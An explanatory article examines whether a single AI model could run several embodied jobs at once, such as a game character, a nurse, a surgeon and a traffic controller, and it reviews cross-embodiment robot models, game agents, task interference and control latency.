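# Can one AI system do many embodied jobs at once? Game characters, nursing, surgery and traffic control

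## What it means for one AI system to hold many roles

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned a wide range of tasks from data instead of following rules written for one task. The best-known models answer questions and write text, but engineers also connect models to robot arms, video game characters and traffic signals. An embodied role is a job that a machine does by acting on a real or simulated environment. Four examples are a video game character, a hospital nurse, a surgeon and a traffic controller. A person can do only one of these jobs at a time, but a model is software that can run in many places at once, which raises the question of whether one AI system could do all four at the same time.

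Whether one AI system can do many embodied jobs at once depends on what counts as one system. Under the loosest definition, the question is mostly whether a model can do each job at all, while the strictest would require a single process to attend to a ward, an operating table and a road network at the same time.

### Weights, instances, contexts and policies

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs are good enough. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and whoever has the file containing them can copy it exactly onto as many computers as they own.

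An instance is one running session of a model. It has its own inputs and working memory, which engineers call the context. The context contains the instructions from the start of the session, the text, images and sensor readings received since, and a record of what the model has done. Two instances of the same weights start out alike and become less alike as their contexts fill. An event in one context doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't affect other instances unless someone connects them or trains the model again on the record.

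Lawyers and researchers use "model" and "system" for different things, though not consistently. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the definitions most confused about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of the trained weights and the network's architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act likewise treats models as components that become systems only when a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. Courts have also had to draw this line. In the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a Chinese court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material and placed the fault in their application,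 not in the underlying model. By this usage, a hospital's nurse robot and a city's traffic controller could contain the same model and still be two systems, though in everyday speech people would probably call them one.

The part of a system that turns observations into actions is its policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard definition:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, g)

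Here aₜ is the action at time t, g is the task, and hₜ is the history of all observations and actions so far. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action, given the history and the task. Because g is an input, a single policy can serve many tasks. Zhu adds that another variable can represent the embodiment, the body or set of controls through which the model acts. The embodiment determines which observations the model can receive and which actions it can take, such as joint movements for a robot arm, button presses for a game character, or light changes for a set of traffic signals.

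### Four meanings of "one system"

Suppose a water main bursts outside a hospital. An AI traffic controller detects the flood through a road camera and closes the street. On a ward above, a nurse robot is getting a patient ready for an ambulance due to leave by that street in half an hour. The information the nurse robot has about the flood depends on how its builders connected it to the traffic controller.

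In the simplest arrangement, the hospital and the city run separate, unconnected instances of a model with identical weights. Information about the flood is in the traffic controller's context but not in the nurse robot's, so the robot carries on preparing the patient. The two instances have the same skills, and either would behave much as the other does if it received the other's inputs, but they share no information about the morning's events. Commercial chatbots already work in roughly this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, notes that Claude can run as several instances simultaneously and can lack persistent memory. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how to draw the boundaries of an AI's identity, points to a drawback of treating the whole model as the unit, which is that theUnit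 is not aware of everything it is doing at one time.

A developer might instead start from one base model and make a variant for each job. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose, changes the model's weights, while an adapter adds a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The nurse robot still has no information about the flood, but the two machines may now react differently to the same input, since one was trained on ward work and the other on junctions. Whether they are still "the same AI" depends partly on the definition. The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes "parameter identity", which requires identical weights, from "pretrain identity", which covers all models descended from one original training run. The nursing and traffic variants are the same AI only in the second sense.

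News of the flood can reach the ward once there is a planner, a slower reasoning model that chooses the next step for several bodies and calls on a policy or tool to carry it out. The traffic controller reports the closure, and the planner stores it in a memory that covers both sites, finds the ambulance booking there, and tells the nurse robot to keep the patient in bed. Any of these steps can fail. The report may be late or too short to be useful, or the planner may not look up the booking. The planner also works from summaries. It has a note that the patient is unsteady, but the pressure readings from the robot's grip stay in the robot. Even so, *Different senses* suggests that all the contexts with access to one memory bank can sensibly count as a single AI, because they share a base of knowledge and are better able to hold shared plans.

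The last arrangement is what most people picture when they hear "a single mind." One instance receives every camera image and sensor reading from the ward and the roads in a single context, and sends out the commands for both. Because information about the flood and the patient is in the same context, the instance can weigh one against the other directly, with no need to pass messages. But each new reading from either place adds to what the instance has to process before it can act again.

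Zhu's notation distinguishes the four cases. Unconnected instances have the same π but different histories h. Specialised variants also differ in π. A planner with shared memory adds a common set of entries to histories that are otherwise separate. A single stream has one history containing the observations from both places, and each of its actions pairs a movement for the robot with a setting for the signals.

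Evidence about one arrangement can easily mislead about another. If a model can already nurse and can already run traffic junctions, unconnected instances can do both at once with a second computer and no new ability. *The Artificial Self* likewise observes that copying lets a single model perform many tasks in parallel. A single stream handling both jobs might fail even though it is good at each. The dangers differ too. A patient's name can pass from the ward to the traffic office only if the instances are connected, for example by writing to one memory. A false entry in shared memory can mislead every body that relies on it but does not affect an isolated copy, whereas a flaw in the weights is present in every identical copy, connected or not.

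Real installations can also combine these arrangements. A planner might direct several specialised variants, each running as many instances. Engineers can also copy a session partway through, so that both copies contain everything from before the split but neither contains what is added to the other afterwards. For example, a nurse robot and a traffic controller could both start from copies of a session containing a briefing on the city's emergency plan.

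There is no agreed way to count the AIs in such a case. Kulveit, in *The Pando Problem* (2025), compares the problem to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah of around 47,000 genetically identical trees on one root system. Each trunk looks like an individual because cutting it down leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, counts by memory. He argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If this view extends to jobs, the unconnected nurse and traffic controller would be two entities. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) sets out several things a model might identify with. Its weights, model family, goal or preferences can each exist in many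 places at once, while an instance exists in only one, and the end of one instance need not be the end of the rest. For someone deciding how to staff a hospital, the number of AIs matters less than how the instances are connected. Whether connected instances behave like one agent is a separate question, and partly an experimental one.

### How the four roles differ

The jobs put very different demands on whatever runs them. The response times below are order-of-magnitude estimates based on the nature of the work, not measurements of particular machines.

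| Role | What it senses | What it acts on | How quickly it must respond | What an error costs | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game character | The game's internal state or screen images; players' words | The character's movements and speech | Fractions of a second in a fight, a second or so in conversation | A spoiled game | Yes, usually by reloading |
| Nurse | The patient's appearance, speech and movement; monitors; charts | The patient's body, medicines, equipment | Fractions of a second when steadying someone; minutes for routine checks | Discomfort, a fall, a wrong dose, a missed decline | Sometimes; a missed check can be made late, but a swallowed drug is hard to recover |
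| Surgeon | The view of the operating site; the position and force of instruments; vital signs | Living tissue, through instruments | Fractions of a second, continuously | Bleeding, lasting injury, death | Seldom; a surgeon can repair a cut but not take it back |
| Traffic controller | Road detectors and cameras, or radar and pilots' radio calls | Signals, or instructions to pilots | Seconds, with less time when a collision threatens | Delay in most cases, a crash in the worst | A queue clears; a crash is permanent |

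The roles that need the fastest reactions are not always the ones with the most at stake. A character in a fast game may have to react sooner than a set of traffic signals, even though almost nothing depends on it. A nursing robot may have to stop halfway through reading a chart to catch a falling patient, so it must handle both slow and fast tasks within the same minute. A system that held all four roles in a single stream would have to keep up with the fastest of them while working as carefully as surgery requires.

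A traffic controller has no arms and never leaves the control room, but it fits part of the definition of an embodied system in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). The paper defines an embodied system as one that is autonomous and in feedback with an environment, receiving inputs through sensors and acting through actuators. The system can be physical, biological or simulated. Road signals under automatic control fit this core of the definition because detectors register a queue, the lights change, the queue shortens, and the detectors register the difference. They fit the rest less well. The definition generally requires a body with physical constraints, and it also requires an identity that persists through time, which a model that operators can stop, copy and restart does not obviously have.

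An older, broader definition removes the difficulty. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) reports a 1999 proposal by Quick and colleagues that a system is embodied in an environment if "perturbatory channels exist between the two", meaning that each can disturb the other. The traffic controller qualifies because cars disturb its detectors and its signals stop the cars. In air traffic control, the channel runs partly through people, because a pilot has to hear an instruction and carry it out. A household thermostat also meets the definition, so being embodied in this sense doesn't show that a job is hard. The game character qualifies too, but *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) reserves its most demanding category, "organismic" embodiment, for physical systems, on the grounds that only physical forces pose a real threat to a system's organisation and boundary.

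### Gato, and the difference between in turn and at once

The best-known early attempt to put very different jobs into one network was Gato, which the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in May 2022. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single set of weights on 604 tasks. The same network could chat, caption images, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached over half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks, though its conversation was weak. DeepMind's summary, also titled *A Generalist Agent* (2022), explains how Gato runs. An operator supplies a prompt, such as a demonstration of the task. The environment returns a first observation, and Gato produces an action one token, or small unit of data, at a time. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. Gato could use only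 the latest 1,024 tokens. The robot arm needed 20 commands a second, or one every 50 milliseconds, so the team kept the network small enough to keep up.

Gato used the same network to chat and to move a robot arm, but in separate runs, each with its own context, one prompt and one environment. Later writers have sometimes blurred this distinction. *Generalist AI Control* (Agyei and Sarhadi, 2026) describes Gato as controlling robots "whilst simultaneously performing language tasks", which is misleading because, although the same weights can do both, no single run did. Agyei and Sarhadi's own controller follows the same pattern. They trained one network on 314,630 demonstrations from 25 simulated systems, including underwater vehicles and chemical processes, and it performed about as well as controllers designed for each system separately. It needs a numbered tag to identify the system it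 is controlling, and it cannot handle a system it was not trained on. Newer models that control many kinds of body, such as the one Szot, Mazoure and colleagues built at Apple (*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, 2024), also take a description of the body as input.

Doing many tasks in turn is a weaker result than holding many jobs at once. It shows that one set of weights can store skills as different as conversation and block-stacking. For unconnected instances, that settles most of the question, because the remaining step is to start more copies and pay for the computers. For a planner with many bodies, or for a single stream, the main difficulties remain untested, because two jobs may need a decision in the same second and information from one may crowd out information from the other. A fair test would run the jobs together and compare the system's performance in each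 with its performance when doing that job alone. Gato's scores come from tasks run separately, so they don't include this comparison.

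## How one network controls many different bodies, real and virtual

Gato could press an Atari button and move a robot arm with the same weights because its designers had turned both actions into tokens. But a common format solves only part of the problem, because robot bodies differ. A network has a fixed number of outputs, while robot arms may have six or seven joints and a humanoid with five-fingered hands has dozens. Joints can turn or slide, and a camera can be on the robot's wrist or head. Even two arms with the same number of joints need different angles to reach the same cup if their segments differ in length, so a command that lifts the cup with one arm can knock it over with the other.

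Most general robot models are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output movement commands. These commands usually come in an action chunk, a short sequence of movements predicted together. Designers must decide what the numbers in a chunk represent and whether they should mean the same thing on every robot.

### Giving different bodies a common set of commands

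The simplest solution is to leave the joints out of the network's output. The network gives only the place where the gripper should go, the angle it should have, and whether it should open or close. Seven numbers are enough: three for position, three for angle and one for the fingers. Separate software on each robot then finds joint angles that put the gripper there. If f is the formula that gives the gripper's position and angle for a set of joint angles q, and x* is the result the network asked for, the software looks for a q such that

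f(q) = x*

Inverse kinematics means calculating the joint angles that bring a robot arm's gripper to a chosen place. A long arm and a short one have different formulas relating joint angles to gripper position, so they bend by different amounts to reach the same place.

Dream-1, a model that the start-up Dream Labs released in October 2026, uses this approach. *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026) reports that the model outputs the gripper's movements instead of joint commands for a particular robot. Because the network doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, it may fail near obstacles, when a joint reaches its limit, or on an arm with an unusual build. For example, the elbow may hit a shelf even though the gripper's destination is clear.

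Gato's method, action tokens, still controls individual joints but represents their movements as something like words. A designer divides the range of each movement into numbered bins. If a joint can turn up to 10 degrees either way in one step, 256 bins are each about 0.08 degrees wide, and a turn of 3 degrees falls in bin 166. The network then predicts bin numbers the way a chatbot predicts text. Any movement of any body can become a sequence of tokens, but the sequences are long. An arm with seven joints and 20 commands a second needs 140 tokens a second at one token per joint. Bin 166 may also turn a shoulder on one robot and a finger on another, so the network has to infer from its other inputs which joint it is moving.

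Another method gives the network as many output slots as the largest body needs and fills the unused slots with blanks, called padding, for smaller bodies. A mask, a list of ones and zeros, marks the slots that the current robot uses, and training ignores the network's output in the rest. The order of the slots matters because if slot 7 held the wrist of one robot and the gripper of another, the network would get conflicting training examples for that slot. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 slots and puts the padding on the left, so that the gripper always occupies the last ones.

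A common format lets a network train on data from many robots, but it doesn't guarantee that a skill learned on one will carry over to another. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) introduces a mechanism called Motion Transfer to address this by helping Google DeepMind's VLA learn from mixed data from several kinds of robot. A humanoid might then open a drawer even though only a pair of table-mounted arms had been trained to do it.

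Designers can also tell the network which body it has. The numbered tag in Agyei and Sarhadi's controller is the crudest way to do this, and it is useless for a body that had no number during training. A description of the body's shape is more promising, because a new robot is likely to resemble parts of several old ones. OmniAct tests this idea on a large scale, and it generates movements by a method that many other robot models share.

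### Flow matching

There is usually more than one good way to move. Suppose that in half the demonstrations in a dataset, the arm goes around a cup on the left, and in the other half it goes around on the right. A network that learns the average of the two will drive the arm into the cup. Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and gradually shifting them until they form one of the movements in the data.

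Let y be a demonstrated action chunk and ε a set of random numbers of the same size. During training, the computer picks a value s between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₛ = (1 − s)ε + s·y

At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. As s grows, the mixture changes at the rate y − ε. The network, written v_θ, receives the mixture and has to predict that rate. OmniAct's training minimises the average squared error of this prediction:

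L = E ‖ M ⊙ ( v_θ(xₛ, s; ℓ, I, G) − (y − ε) ) ‖²

Here ℓ is the instruction, I the camera images, G the description of the robot's body, and M the mask that cancels the blank slots. E is the average over many random draws.

If a joint turned by 10 degrees in the demonstration and the random number is −2, the mixture halfway along is 4 and the correct prediction is 12. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration, so the computer draws a random number and follows the network's predictions in small steps. If it starts at −2 and the predicted rate is 12, four steps of 3 degrees bring it to 10. A different random number might lead to the other side of the cup. The computer processes all the joints and all the moments in the chunk together instead of producing them one token at a time.

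### OmniAct: a million robots that nobody built

Fan and colleagues released OmniAct in November 2026. They describe each robot to the network with a kinematic graph, a map of its joints and the links between them. The points are the joints, the parts that drive the gripper, the fingertips, and marked spots such as the one between the fingers where the robot grasps things. For each point, the network receives its type, its position, the axis along or around which it moves, and its current setting, as well as the number of links between each pair of points.

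Joints have different ranges and units, so Fan and colleagues put their settings on a common scale:

p = κ(q − c)

In this formula, q is the joint's position, c is the middle of its range, and κ converts the units to radians for joints that turn and to decimetres for joints that slide. For example, a joint at 120 degrees in a range of 0 to 180 degrees is 30 degrees past its middle, so p ≈ 0.52.

Earlier policies also received descriptions of the robot, but often in a form unrelated to the scene. OmniAct gives the network every joint's position in the three-dimensional coordinates of each camera. If a cup appears in the middle of an image, the network also has the elbow's position relative to that view. To calculate these positions, the software needs the cameras' exact locations and orientations, which are easier to obtain in a laboratory than in a house.

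A network can't learn how body shape affects movement from a handful of robots, so the team generated its own robots. A program drew random designs for arms, with different joints, lengths, weights and motors. It discarded the 84.4% that collided with themselves, then the 97.5% of the rest that could not reach typical grasping positions, which left about four designs in a thousand. A planning program then attempted tasks with the remaining designs in simulated rooms and succeeded a little over a third of the time. The team kept the successful attempts, which came to 1,029,605 demonstrations from 800,196 different robots, or 2,740 hours of movement. The six kinds of task were picking up an object, opening things, closing things, and three versions of moving an object to a given place. The network is small, with 400 million weights. It predicts 31 steps of movement, carries out the first eight,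 then takes new images and predicts again.

For the main test, the team ran 2,000 simulated episodes with robots and rooms that had not appeared in training. They then tried the model on two real arms without further training. One was a Franka, a common laboratory arm. The other was an OpenYAM, a small, light arm with a shorter reach than almost 99% of the training robots and a gripper unlike theirs.

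| Model | Unseen simulated robots | Real Franka arm | Real OpenYAM arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 63.0% | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| UMI, with all cameras | 57.9% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| π0.5 | 17.8% | 13 of 20 | Failed or moved unsafely every time |
| MolmoAct2 | 14.7% | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| DreamZero | 10.0% | 15 of 20 | Failed or moved unsafely every time |

OmniAct's lead over π0.5, a well-known model from the company Physical Intelligence, is weak evidence that the kinematic graph helps. The version of π0.5 in this test had specialised in the Franka arm, whereas OmniAct had trained on the same six tasks, in the same simulator, with hundreds of thousands of bodies. UMI is the fairer comparison because the team trained it on OmniAct's own demonstrations. It lacked the graph and scored only 5.1 points less than OmniAct. OmniAct also lost 5.1 points when the team removed the graph and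 changed nothing else. Most of its advantage in simulation therefore seems to come from the training data. On the OpenYAM, though, the version of UMI trained on the same data never succeeded, while OmniAct succeeded 13 times. This suggests that a description of the body matters most when the body is unusual. OmniAct's lead over MolmoAct2 on that arm is less certain, since a difference of six successes in 20 attempts could be partly luck, but it is still notable because MolmoAct2 had trained on this type of arm and OmniAct hadn't.

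The network's movements also varied with the object and the body. It picked up a cube from above but turned the wrist to take a knife from the side. A short arm approached an object at the edge of its reach almost horizontally, while the OpenYAM took an object at the same distance from above.

Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, as a controller that chose new movements every five steps. On the kinds of task both models attempted, Astra succeeded in 41.1% of episodes and OmniAct in 64.7%. With twice as many steps, Astra reached 54.8%, within ten percentage points of the specialist model, partly because it kept trying new approaches after a failure. Astra's percentages are rough, since they are consistent with a sample of only 73 episodes. Anthropic also had some success when it connected chat models without robotics training to several robot bodies.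 On a good run, a model could write its own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze, or move a plate from a counter to a stove. None could control a humanoid without a separate policy trained for the purpose.

Every OmniAct robot was a single arm on a fixed base, and each ran in its own episode. The results therefore apply to unconnected copies of the same network. The authors leave two-armed robots, humanoids and vehicles for later work.

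### Gemini Robotics 2: three bodies from one set of weights

Google DeepMind's system controls far fewer bodies, but they differ more from one another. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that can make a humanoid walk, crouch and handle objects, and can also control stationary two-armed robots. A separate planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, breaks longer jobs into steps. In one demonstration, the humanoid Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf.

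The success rates DeepMind published in July 2026 come from a single checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. According to gmagazine, that checkpoint controlled three bodies: Apollo 2 with one make of five-fingered hand, Apollo 2 with another, and a pair of Franka arms with two-fingered grippers.

| Body | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
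| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
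| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two Franka arms with grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| Two Franka arms with grippers | Pack sets of tools | 78.9% |
| Two Franka arms with grippers | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

One set of weights can run bodies as different as a walking humanoid and a pair of fixed arms, but not equally well. The arms with simple grippers did best overall, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that DeepMind still considers work with many fingers challenging. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, which changed along with the body. The same hand took a bulb out 92% of the time but put one in only 36% of the time, probably because a bulb has to line up with the thread before it will turn.

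These rates have already risen. DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 after testing it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox. On a Mercedes-Benz production line, the new model succeeded 96% of the time. At that rate, a robot handling one part a minute would still make about 19 errors in an eight-hour shift.

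### How much practice a new body needs

Hospitals and factories often own robots that the model's makers never used. The amount of data needed to make such a robot useful has fallen quickly, and several groups have measured it in different ways.

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. Parada writes that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for two robots that were not in the model's original training data, the SO101 arm and the Dexmate. As the hours of data per task increased, success on the SO101 rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, compared with a rise from 0% to 6.7% for the previous version. On the Dexmate, success rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, compared with 13.3% to 33.3% for the previous version. The SO101 figures match one and eight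 successes in 15 attempts, so that test may have been small. The new version inherits motion transfer, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from it, since other parts of the model may have changed too. Google DeepMind also warns that the model is weak at unfamiliar tasks and at controlling robots with many joints.

Further training of this kind produces a variant of the model for each robot, and the company Generalist AI has measured how far such variants move from the original weights. Its model GEN-1 learned from more than half a million hours of physical work with about 9,000 variations of hands, grippers and tools. The company then fine-tuned the model for individual tools and calculated the change in its weights:

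ΔW = W_ft − W₀

Fine-tuning the model for different tools changed its weights by 2.5% to 11.4% relative to their original size, and a power screwdriver required a larger change than a pair of tongs. Fine-tuning for whisks changed the part of the network that processes images and other sensor readings much more than fine-tuning for vegetable peelers did, perhaps because a whisk's thin wires are hard to see. The company also swapped the tool on a robot's arm in the middle of a task. The model found another way to reach the goal with the new tool, without any change to its weights.

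When Generalist AI first introduced GEN-1, the model's initial training data contained no robot recordings. Generalist AI explains that the model had to learn a robot's body and a new task at the same time, from about an hour of robot data.

Its successor needs much less. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, a person demonstrates a new task once, and the recording of 3 to 12 seconds goes into the model's context, which holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. The robot attempts the task immediately. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Fine-tuning on five minutes of demonstrations per task raised the average to 83%. This took only ten adjustments, which changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI takes this as a sign that fine-tuning mostly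 rearranges knowledge the model already has.

Learning from context alone affects what counts as one system, because a thousand robots could run identical weights and still do a thousand different jobs, each with a different demonstration in its context. The company found that skills learned this way are more brittle than fine-tuned ones, so for now an operator has to choose between keeping the weights identical across robots and fine-tuning each robot to make it more reliable.

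Dream-1 needs no demonstration from a new robot, as long as the robot has two arms with simple grippers. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) calls it a world action model. As 吕 explains, this type of model predicts both how the scene will look next and how the robot should move. Customers' robots send camera images and other readings over the internet to the company's computers, which send back movements. Testers in Paris, Seoul, Shenzhen, Singapore, Jakarta and several American cities have used Dream-1 to stack cups, fold boxes and sort sweets. It could also control the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot.

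This is one of the clearest examples of a single model controlling bodies around the world, through separate sessions that use the same weights. Nothing suggests that the robot in Paris receives information from the one in Seoul. The videos show what the model can do on a good attempt, and Dream Labs chose which of the simulated ones to publish. The model's average score in the company's own evaluation was a more modest 59% per task. 吕 adds that Dream-1 doesn't cover walking, many-fingered hands or whole-body control.

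### Screen images in, button presses out

Virtual bodies vary too, but game characters have an advantage over robots because every computer game already has controls designed for human hands. DeepMind's SIMA 2, presented in November 2025, uses these controls as a player would. It receives images of the screen and written or spoken instructions, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's code or internal state. Key presses serve the same purpose as gripper commands do for robots, and the game turns each press into the movement of a character's legs or a vehicle's wheels. The network still has to learn what the keys do, because the key that opens a door in one game may make the character eat food in another.

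SIMA 2, which is built on DeepMind's Gemini model, completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA. It also did better than its predecessor in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. It can improve in a new game by practising without human players. A Gemini model sets tasks and scores the attempts, and the developers train the next version of the agent on the results. DeepMind repeated this in worlds generated by Genie 3, another of its models. SIMA 2 still struggled with long, multi-step tasks and had only a short memory of what it had done.

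NitroGen, which NVIDIA and its academic partners released in December 2025, takes images of the screen and outputs button presses and stick movements for a game controller. It learned from 40,000 hours of videos of people playing more than 1,000 games. The researchers chose videos in which players had put a picture of their controller on the screen, so that software could detect which buttons they pressed. When the team trained NitroGen further on a game it hadn't seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of a network trained from scratch (for example, 61% instead of 40%). NitroGen could fight or race as a game character, but it can't follow a player's spoken or written instructions.

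There is some evidence that training on games helps with robot tasks. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on recordings of people playing computer games, then trained it further on robot tasks. The model reached 96.6% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, but it didn't go directly from games to controlling the arm. DeepMind regards the skills SIMA 2 learned, such as navigation and tool use, as useful for future robots, but it tested SIMA 2 in virtual worlds.

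The evidence is stronger when the simulation contains a robot rather than a game character. OmniAct learned entirely in simulation and then succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts on real arms. GEN-1.5 had no simulated data in its main training, yet a recording of a simulated robot was enough to show a real one what to do. A simulated arm has joints and a gripper like a real one. A game character usually picks up a cup at the press of a key, which gives the network no practice in choosing a grip or noticing that the cup has slipped.

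### Whether jobs interfere inside one network

If one network learns several jobs, each may help or harm the others. Let g_A be the gradient for job A, meaning the direction in weight space that increases the network's error on A fastest, and let g_B be the same for job B. Training on A moves the weights a small distance η against g_A. To a first approximation, this changes the error on B by

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

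Practice at A reduces the error on B when the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, which makes the product positive, and increases it when they point in opposite directions. A nurse robot and a surgical robot might both benefit from learning how soft objects bend, but the firm grip that steadies a patient would harm a blood vessel. The network can learn both responses if its inputs make clear which job it is doing. The risk that practice at one job will worsen another is greatest when the inputs are ambiguous or the network is too small to store everything.

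Several results show that training on one job or body can help a model with others. In tests of RynnBrain 1.1, an embodied model from Alibaba, joint training raised final success from 86.67% to 91.67%. If both percentages come from the same number of attempts, that number could be as low as 60, and the gain would then be three attempts. OmniAct's success fell by 6.5 points when Fan and colleagues kept only half of the training robots, and by 26.8 points when they kept an eighth. Each robot had contributed only one or two demonstrations, so removing robots also removed about the same share of the training data. Practice with many bodies may help with new ones, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of having more data.

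Other results suggest the opposite. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment Collaboration, a group of robotics laboratories, pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data, a small network called RT-1-X did better on average than the laboratory's own method. For robots with a lot of data, it did worse than the same type of network trained on that robot's data alone. A much larger network, RT-2-X, did not have this problem, so the interference came more from the small network's limited capacity than from a conflict between the robots.

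OmniAct also had a weak point on the simulated Franka arm, where Fan and colleagues compared it with models specialised in that arm. It had the highest overall success rate, at 69.1% against 63.0% for the next best, but it closed things in only 52.8% of episodes, while MolmoAct2 did so in 76.3%. The models differed in training data and design, so this doesn't prove that learning other bodies or tasks made OmniAct worse at closing things. Still, a generalist with the best average can be much worse than a specialist at a particular task, which would matter more than the average to a hospital that needed that task.

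Specialisation also has a drawback. Generalist AI found that GEN-1.5 improvised more when it had less fine-tuning. After a single adjustment on five minutes of data, it removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl, although no demonstration in that data included such an obstacle. The company suspects that a lightly adjusted model keeps more of its general experience. It also found that fine-tuning moved the weights in a different direction for each task, which is a reason to give each role its own small adapter and leave the shared weights unchanged.

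This interference all happens during training, so it can't arise between separate instances once the weights are fixed. Jobs sharing a single stream would also compete for space in the context. GEN-1.5's context holds 30 seconds, so one 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for everything the robot observes, and two leave six. The company has put two demonstrations in the context at once, but the robot performed the tasks one after the other, first unzipping a pouch and then taking out the money.

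### From short tasks to whole jobs

Most of these tests consist of picking up, moving, opening or closing things. OmniAct's demonstrations last 9.6 seconds on average, and Generalist AI describes GEN-1.5's tasks as simple and short. A shift in any of the four roles lasts hours and includes many moments when the right action is to do nothing.

Playing a game character is closest to what the models can already do, since SIMA 2 and NitroGen act in the same kinds of game, using the same controls as a person. For nursing, the most relevant figure may be Gemini Robotics 2's 45.7% success rate at picking objects up from the floor, a routine job on a ward. But in these tests the robot was handling objects, whereas a patient can lean, resist or faint. DeepMind also evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on stationary arms handling objects.

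Surgery leaves less room for retrying after a failure, which is how GPT-6 Astra raised its score. Traffic control needs only simple commands, because a set of signals has few safe combinations and there are no joints or grippers to control. But it is hard to predict how hundreds of drivers will respond over the next few minutes, and nothing in OmniAct's million robots or NitroGen's thousand games trains a network to do that for a real city.

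## Why fast movement is split from slow reasoning, and where each runs

A success rate doesn't include the time a robot spends standing still while its model computes. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that came within ten percentage points of OmniAct in simulation, is an extreme case. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra completed more than 97% of the episodes in one simulated test of table-top work, but each episode took nearly an hour of computing. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that one call to the model takes 18.56 seconds, and mentions a robot that needed four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder. Two calls would use up the 37 seconds that a BMW production line allows for loading a part.

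Moving a body takes a control loop in which sensors measure the body's position, a computer works out a correction, the motors apply it, and the sensors measure again. The correction is useful only if little has changed since the measurement. A cup that slips out of a gripper falls 2 millimetres in 20 milliseconds and 5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, and reaches the floor from table height in about 0.4 seconds. Astra's answer would arrive about 18 seconds after the cup landed. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that an attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds because the model was too slow.

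The delay comes from the way language models produce text. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimate the shortest possible time for each operation in a model as

t = max(C / c, B / b)

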